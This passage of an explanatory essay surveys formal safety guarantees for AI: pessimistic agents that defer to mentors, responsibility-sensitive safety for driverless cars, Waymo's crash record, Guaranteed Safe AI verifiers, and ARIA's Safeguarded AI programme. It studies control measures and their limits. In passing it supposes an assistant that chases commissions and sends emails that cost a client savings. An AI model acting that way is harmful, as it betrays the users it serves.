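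5. The same argument works for any number of presses, so a general agent must keep pressing the button forever. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 presses is below 1%, and this chance approaches zero as the presses continue.

The event can be avoided only if the opportunities for it stop. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself, because an advanced agent acting freely in the world would normally have that ability. But the theorem covers any event, including one that harms people, such as poisoning a river. To prevent that, it may be enough to remove a few specific actions, as a shield does. The designers then need a model to determine which actions could poison the river.

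Unlike the argument from Rice's theorem, this one shows a real trade-off between generality and safe consequences. More computing power doesn't help, because past evidence can never rule out that the next press leads to heaven. The agent can either keep testing that possibility or give up its claim to do as well as possible in every environment.

The theorem's standard of generality is very high, though. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that if a computer can simulate every physical process, this class of environments includes every one that could physically exist. One of the theorem's authors doesn't meet the standard, because as a child he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he never tried. AIXI, an idealized agent that *From AGI to ASI* treats as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence, doesn't meet it either. AIXI weighs the possible environments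 by their probability, and it may decide that further experiments aren't worth the risk. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out extremely capable agents that decline to press the button. It also doesn't establish how soon the disaster happens.

### Asking a mentor or assuming the worst

An agent that doesn't experiment freely needs another source of information. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose its exploratory actions. Mentee defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run, its expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's, and its probability of deferring falls to zero.

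In a test on a simulated grid with hidden traps, Mentee had a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor choose about 7% of the actions and earned more than both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. But this safety covers only Mentee's exploration, and it may still cause a disaster when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs.

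Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, extend the protection to the agent's own choices. Their pessimistic agent works as follows:

1. It keeps a list of possible models of the world, weighted by how well they fit its observations. The true model must be on the list.
2. It takes the most probable models until together they cover a chosen share β of the total weight, such as 95%.
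3. It judges each plan by the expected reward under the worst of those models and prefers the plan with the best worst case.
4. It lets the mentor act if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

The safety proof mirrors the argument about the red button, in which an imaginary heaven forces the general agent to press it. For any event that has never happened, we can imagine a model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, every observation fits both models equally well, so the imagined model never loses weight relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the pessimistic agent keeps the imagined model among those it considers. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

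More precisely, the probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time by its own choice is at most

(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the true model's initial weight and *c* is the imagined model's weight relative to it. Suppose *w* is one in a thousand and *c* is one in a hundred. To keep the probability below 1%, the agent must consider enough models to cover all but a ten-millionth of the total weight. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which should give the true model much more weight.

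This is the best available answer to the missing definition of harm, because nobody has to define the event. A program only has to be able, in principle, to recognize it within certain limits on time and memory. The guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that the mentor won't cause the event either.

The drawback is that the agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. The proof applies equally to the first disaster and the first cure for a disease, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't produce either on its own initiative. The agent is guaranteed only to match the mentor's performance, though it can do better. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two familiar actions, the agent learns to favor the one with the higher reward. The protection also ends once the event has happened. If one email has already cost a client her savings, the theorem no longer rules out the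 agent sending another like it. Running the agent as described would also take far too much computation, except with a very simple set of models.

It is also unclear how often a practical agent would have to ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that an agent that asks on an ever-smaller share of its steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in some settings, even if its mentor never would. The agent can do much better if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn, and if what is right in one situation is nearly right in similar ones.

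The later work by Plaut and colleagues shows that under such conditions an agent can earn nearly as much as its mentor while asking less often over time. But the share of steps on which it asks may fall very slowly. If *n* numbers describe each situation, their upper limit on the number of questions over *T* steps grows in proportion to *T* raised to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring other factors, that limit is about 3% of the first million steps when one number describes a situation, and more than half of them when ten do. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are, even though Dan and Erin could look almost identical in Alice's files.

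### When outcomes are easier to predict than moves

People can sometimes predict the result of a system's actions better than the actions themselves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, the online encyclopedia founded by AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. Its programmers couldn't predict all its moves, but they had good reason to expect it to win. The article names this uncertainty after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about a character much more intelligent than himself.

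Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each move, you estimate how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks one at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably stronger than you realized, and your position is worse than you thought. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a blunder. Your predictions of the individual moves therefore don't contain what you know about the outcome.

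This is a good objection to Wolfram's inference from irreducible behavior to unpredictable results, but it justifies confidence, not a guarantee. Deep Blue won its 1997 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the first game. The forecast also depends on knowing what the system is trying to achieve. If Alice's assistant is very good at earning commissions, we can be confident that it will earn them, but we can infer little from that about whether Dan will be better off.

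Chess does allow hard guarantees about outcomes in some positions. Programmers have compiled tables that give the result of every endgame with up to seven pieces, including the kings. An engine that starts from a winning position and follows these tables will win, whatever its opponent does. This guarantee is possible because the rules completely describe what can happen on the board and everyone agrees on what checkmate is. It doesn't cover events off the board, such as someone unplugging the engine, which could make it lose on time.

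## Attempts to prove consequences safe: driverless cars and Guaranteed Safe AI

Other drivers can do things that no traffic rule allows, so a driverless car can't have the kind of guarantee that a chess engine gets from an endgame table. Engineers can still prove that the car itself will behave well, but not that the outcome will be good. Researchers later proposed proofs about the effects of powerful AI systems in general, and a British government agency has funded work on them since 2024.

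### A car that never causes a crash

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) rules out any guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. A car on a busy highway may be surrounded by other cars, and it can do nothing to stop one of them from swerving into it. The only sure way to avoid being surrounded is to stay in the parking lot.

The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a guarantee that the car will never *cause* a crash. RSS formalizes the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when they might harm others. A car must not run into the vehicle ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must also take care where it can't see well and avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another.

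The rule about the vehicle ahead has the simplest formula. In the worst case, the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating and hasn't yet reacted. The smallest safe gap is then

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

or zero if this is negative. Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *w* is the front car's speed and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The rear car accelerates by at most *a* while reacting and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*.

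Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose both cars are traveling at 30 meters per second (67 miles an hour). The rear car reacts in half a second, *a* is 2 meters per second squared, *b* is 5 and *B* is 8.

1. While reacting, the rear car travels 15.25 meters and speeds up to 31 meters per second.
2. It then needs 31²/10 = 96.1 meters to stop.
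3. The front car stops within 30²/16 = 56.25 meters.
4. The gap must be at least 15.25 + 96.1 − 56.25 = 55.1 meters.

The two-second rule that driving instructors teach gives 60 meters at this speed. At half the speed, the formula requires only about 19 meters.

If the gap falls below the minimum, then after its reaction time the car must brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. After stopping, it may not start again until the gap is safe. The proof that it never hits the car ahead is by induction. When the gap first shrinks to the minimum, it is just large enough for the worst case, so the car can't collide before it regains a safe gap or stops. The same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal proof of this part of RSS in a theorem prover, and a method for turning the proven model into Python code that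 keeps the guarantee.

The rule also takes little computation. The car calculates a limit on its acceleration for each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest. This works because the rules for following another car never require speeding up. If they also required a car to accelerate when another approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### Safety against traffic flow

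Each assumption in the formula affects how many cars a road can carry. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives how many cars per hour one lane can carry if every car is 5 meters long, travels at 30 meters per second and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

| Assumptions | Minimum gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 55 m | 1,800 |
| Rear car takes 1 second to react | 77 m | 1,300 |
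| Front car may brake at 10 instead of 8 | 66 m | 1,500 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 111 m | 930 |
| Rear car always brakes at 6 or more instead of 5 | 39 m | 2,450 |

Allowing for harder braking by the car ahead makes the guarantee cover more real situations, but it halves the traffic in the extreme case. Faster reactions and better brakes recover some of that loss, so the same guarantee reduces traffic less when cars are more capable.

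The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the rule assumes. With a gap of 55 meters, if the front car brakes at 10 meters per second squared instead of 8, the rear car could hit it at about 24 miles an hour despite following the rule. In practice the rear car would probably brake harder than the required minimum and stop in time, but the guarantee doesn't cover that.

A guarantee of no crashes at all requires every road user to cooperate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that nobody crashes if all road users respond properly and stay within the assumed limits. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to cars with human drivers by having the car brake preventively, and its guarantee also assumes that everyone complies.

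RSS also assumes that the car has correctly located the other vehicles. For sensing, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on statistics and redundant sensors. If each of two independent systems misses a dangerous object in one hour out of 32,000, both miss one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can therefore test each system on a manageable amount of recorded driving. But this calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, and heavy fog could blind both systems at once.

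### Judging a fleet by its record

The alternative to a proof is to drive many miles and count the crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered this hopeless for rare events. They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and guessed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. That means one per billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Even driving that far wouldn't give much confidence, because a car with exactly that accident rate has about a 37% chance of driving a billion hours without a fatal accident. They also argued that testing would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

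Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, has since collected extensive data on more common events. Its safety page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

These differences are far too large to be luck. The smallest reduction in injury crashes, 48%, was for rear-end crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these presumably include many in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind, which RSS doesn't guarantee to prevent either.

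The record has gaps, however. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference. It pools data from all versions of its software, although the newest miles carry the most weight because the fleet has grown. The comparison covers only surface streets, since Waymo's freeway mileage is still small.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure six days earlier, and that another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, as it had in May after similar incidents. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, describes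 the recall and software update that preceded the cars' return in the summer. The update was supposed to help them handle closures.

According to Waymo, there were no injuries or collisions, so injury statistics might not have revealed this problem even if they had included freeways. The regulator acted on the cars' behavior, which RSS also covers. But a proof about following distances wouldn't have kept the cars out of a closed lane, because a car can drive into one while keeping a safe distance from everything around it. The rules would have had to cover closures, and the car would have had to recognize one.

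The automated-driving researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that Waymo's software changes constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven on older versions. Waymo says it evaluates each new version against acceptance criteria before release. This is a sensible precaution but not a hard guarantee, and the update that followed the May incidents didn't prevent the November ones.

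### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend safety proofs from cars to AI systems that could do almost anything. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only way to guarantee a controllable artificial general intelligence. They distinguish a world that merely turns out to be safe from one that people have strong reasons beforehand to believe will be safe. They also believe people can model physical, digital and even social systems precisely enough to define formal limits on what an AI may do.

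Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what such a guarantee needs:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* establishes that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation instead of a promise that none will occur. The world model has to describe only the effects that matter to the specification, and where possible it should err on the side of caution.

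In the intended use, a general AI proposes a plan along with a certificate, which is evidence for a simple program, the verifier, to check. The verifier admits only plans with valid certificates. As with machine-checked proofs, nobody has to trust the AI that found the plan.

Suppose an AI manages fuel purchases for a power station. The specification allows at most a 0.1% chance that the station ever runs out. According to the world model, under the AI's proposed plan the stock rises by one truckload each day with probability 2/3 and falls by one with probability 1/3, and the station starts with 10 truckloads. The AI submits a certificate, a function that gives a stock of *n* truckloads the score (1/2)ⁿ. The verifier checks four things:

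1. The score is never negative.
2. It is at least 1 when the station has run out, since (1/2)⁰ = 1.
3. It never rises on average from one day to the next. From *n* truckloads, the average score the next day is 2/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, which equals (1/2)ⁿ.
4. The starting score, (1/2)¹⁰ or about 0.098%, is within the limit of 0.1%.

These checks are enough to bound the probability *p* that the station runs out. The outcomes in which it runs out contribute at least *p* to the average score, and the average can't rise above its starting value, so *p* is at most 0.098%. The AI may have needed a long search to find the function, but checking it takes a few lines of algebra. For complicated systems, the certificate can be a neural network that the AI has trained for this purpose.

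### Objections and replies

The verifier in this example checks the arithmetic, but it can't check that real deliveries match the world model. If the stock rises with a probability of only 60%, the true chance of running out is 1.7%, about 17 times the limit.

Most of the criticism concerns this gap between the model and the world. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things, and that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. For example, proving that a new molecule will harm nobody would require a far better model of human biology than any that exists, and measurements that nobody can take. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, adds that a proof may become irrelevant when physicists next revise the laws of physics. This seems a smaller worry than Dickson's,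 since a new physical theory would hardly change predictions about everyday events such as the arrival of fuel trucks.

*Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2022) raises similar problems but treats them as engineering challenges. Designers of a driverless car may not know which things in its environment to model, and human behavior is especially hard to describe. No one can formally define what a pedestrian looks like, so the paper suggests specifying the behavior of the whole system instead, for example that the car keeps a minimum distance from every object.

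Proponents have several replies, each with a drawback. One is to make the model conservative. If the verifier assumes only that the probability of a rise is at least 60%, the power station can still meet its guarantee, but it must start with 18 truckloads instead of 10. If the probability might be 50% or lower, no starting stock is large enough and the verifier must reject the plan.

Another reply is to accept a limit on the probability of harm, as Dalrymple and colleagues do. This makes guarantees possible in environments where certainty isn't. But small probabilities add up across many systems, so a company with 1,000 stations like the one in the example should expect about one of them to run out eventually.

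Seshia and colleagues recommend identifying the assumptions a proof needs and monitoring them while the system runs, so that a backup can take over when one fails. This helps most when a failed assumption is immediately obvious. In the fuel example, it would take around 200 days of records to distinguish a probability of 60% from a probability of two-thirds with reasonable confidence, and a station that runs out will probably do so early, while its stock is still low.

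The remaining reply is to limit proofs to domains that people can model well. Digital systems are the best candidates because engineers designed them to follow exact rules. But this gives up much of the original goal, since verifying a computer network doesn't stop an AI from persuading somebody to do something harmful.

### ARIA's programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved in this direction. David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 paper, was the programme's first director. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in fields where errors are dangerous. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

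The programme had strands for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. Its theory teams have worked on languages for writing world models, specifications and certificates. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the goal is a single, dissertation-length definition of these languages. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine applications teams working on guarantees for safety-critical uses.

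In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main phase of its machine-learning strand, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have selected none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary AI models to gain the necessary skills soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this strand to the mathematical tools.

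It later dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems as well. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the agency had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the hypothesis that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available, but they did. A gatekeeper constrains only the AI systems that people put behind it, so it offers much less protection if anyone can use an equally capable system without one.

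Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, revised the programme's aims in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient. It will start with cybersecurity and may later return to physical systems such as energy grids. By early December, ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android phones.

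The case for starting with software is strong. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann points to an American military research programme that built verified flight-control software, including software for a helicopter, that expert attackers couldn't break. The obstacle has been the labour of writing proofs, which took about 27 person-years for the 9,300 lines of the seL4 core. AI can now do much of that work. ARIA's teams work in eight-week sprints, and independent attackers test the output of each sprint. Ammann concedes that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system is still hard.

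ARIA's results so far are mainly theory, tools under construction and models of particular systems. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of models of those chains. This is useful preparation for a gatekeeper, but it doesn't yet test whether a general AI can do valuable work behind one. The programme ends in 2027.

### Is proof the right standard?

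Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI, think that a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, and they approve of taking justified risks. In If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, they reject the assumption, sometimes made by critics, that people who want a halt are demanding a proof of safety that no technology could meet.

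They illustrate their point about proofs with rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. It may be possible to prove from a circuit diagram that a program can't change a particular memory cell. Yet the program can still change that cell by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side, which disturbs it electrically. So even a digital system, the most favorable case for proofs, can behave differently from its model. Ammann's plans include verifying software against models of the hardware it runs on, which could cover attacks like this one, but only those that somebody has thought to model.

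Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt because they expect disaster by default, not because they can't exclude a small risk. In their analogy, the car is heading for a cliff, not just driving with faulty seatbelts. If they are right about the danger, the case for a halt doesn't depend on whether it is reasonable to demand proof of safety. Critics have to dispute their estimate of the danger, because pointing out that bridges and airplanes don't come with proofs either doesn't address it.

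Most of the proofs that ARIA is now funding wouldn't change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds either. A verified firewall makes it harder for an AI to break into a power grid, but it doesn't affect what a superintelligence would want, which is what worries them.

Driverless cars suggest why statistical evidence can't simply replace proof for the most dangerous systems. California could take Waymo's cars off the freeways and wait for better software because the cars' mistakes had killed no one and the regulator was still in control. Waymo could build its record only because it could keep driving after each crash. Nobody can collect such a record for failures that people wouldn't survive, so any assurance against them has to come from something other than counting failures.
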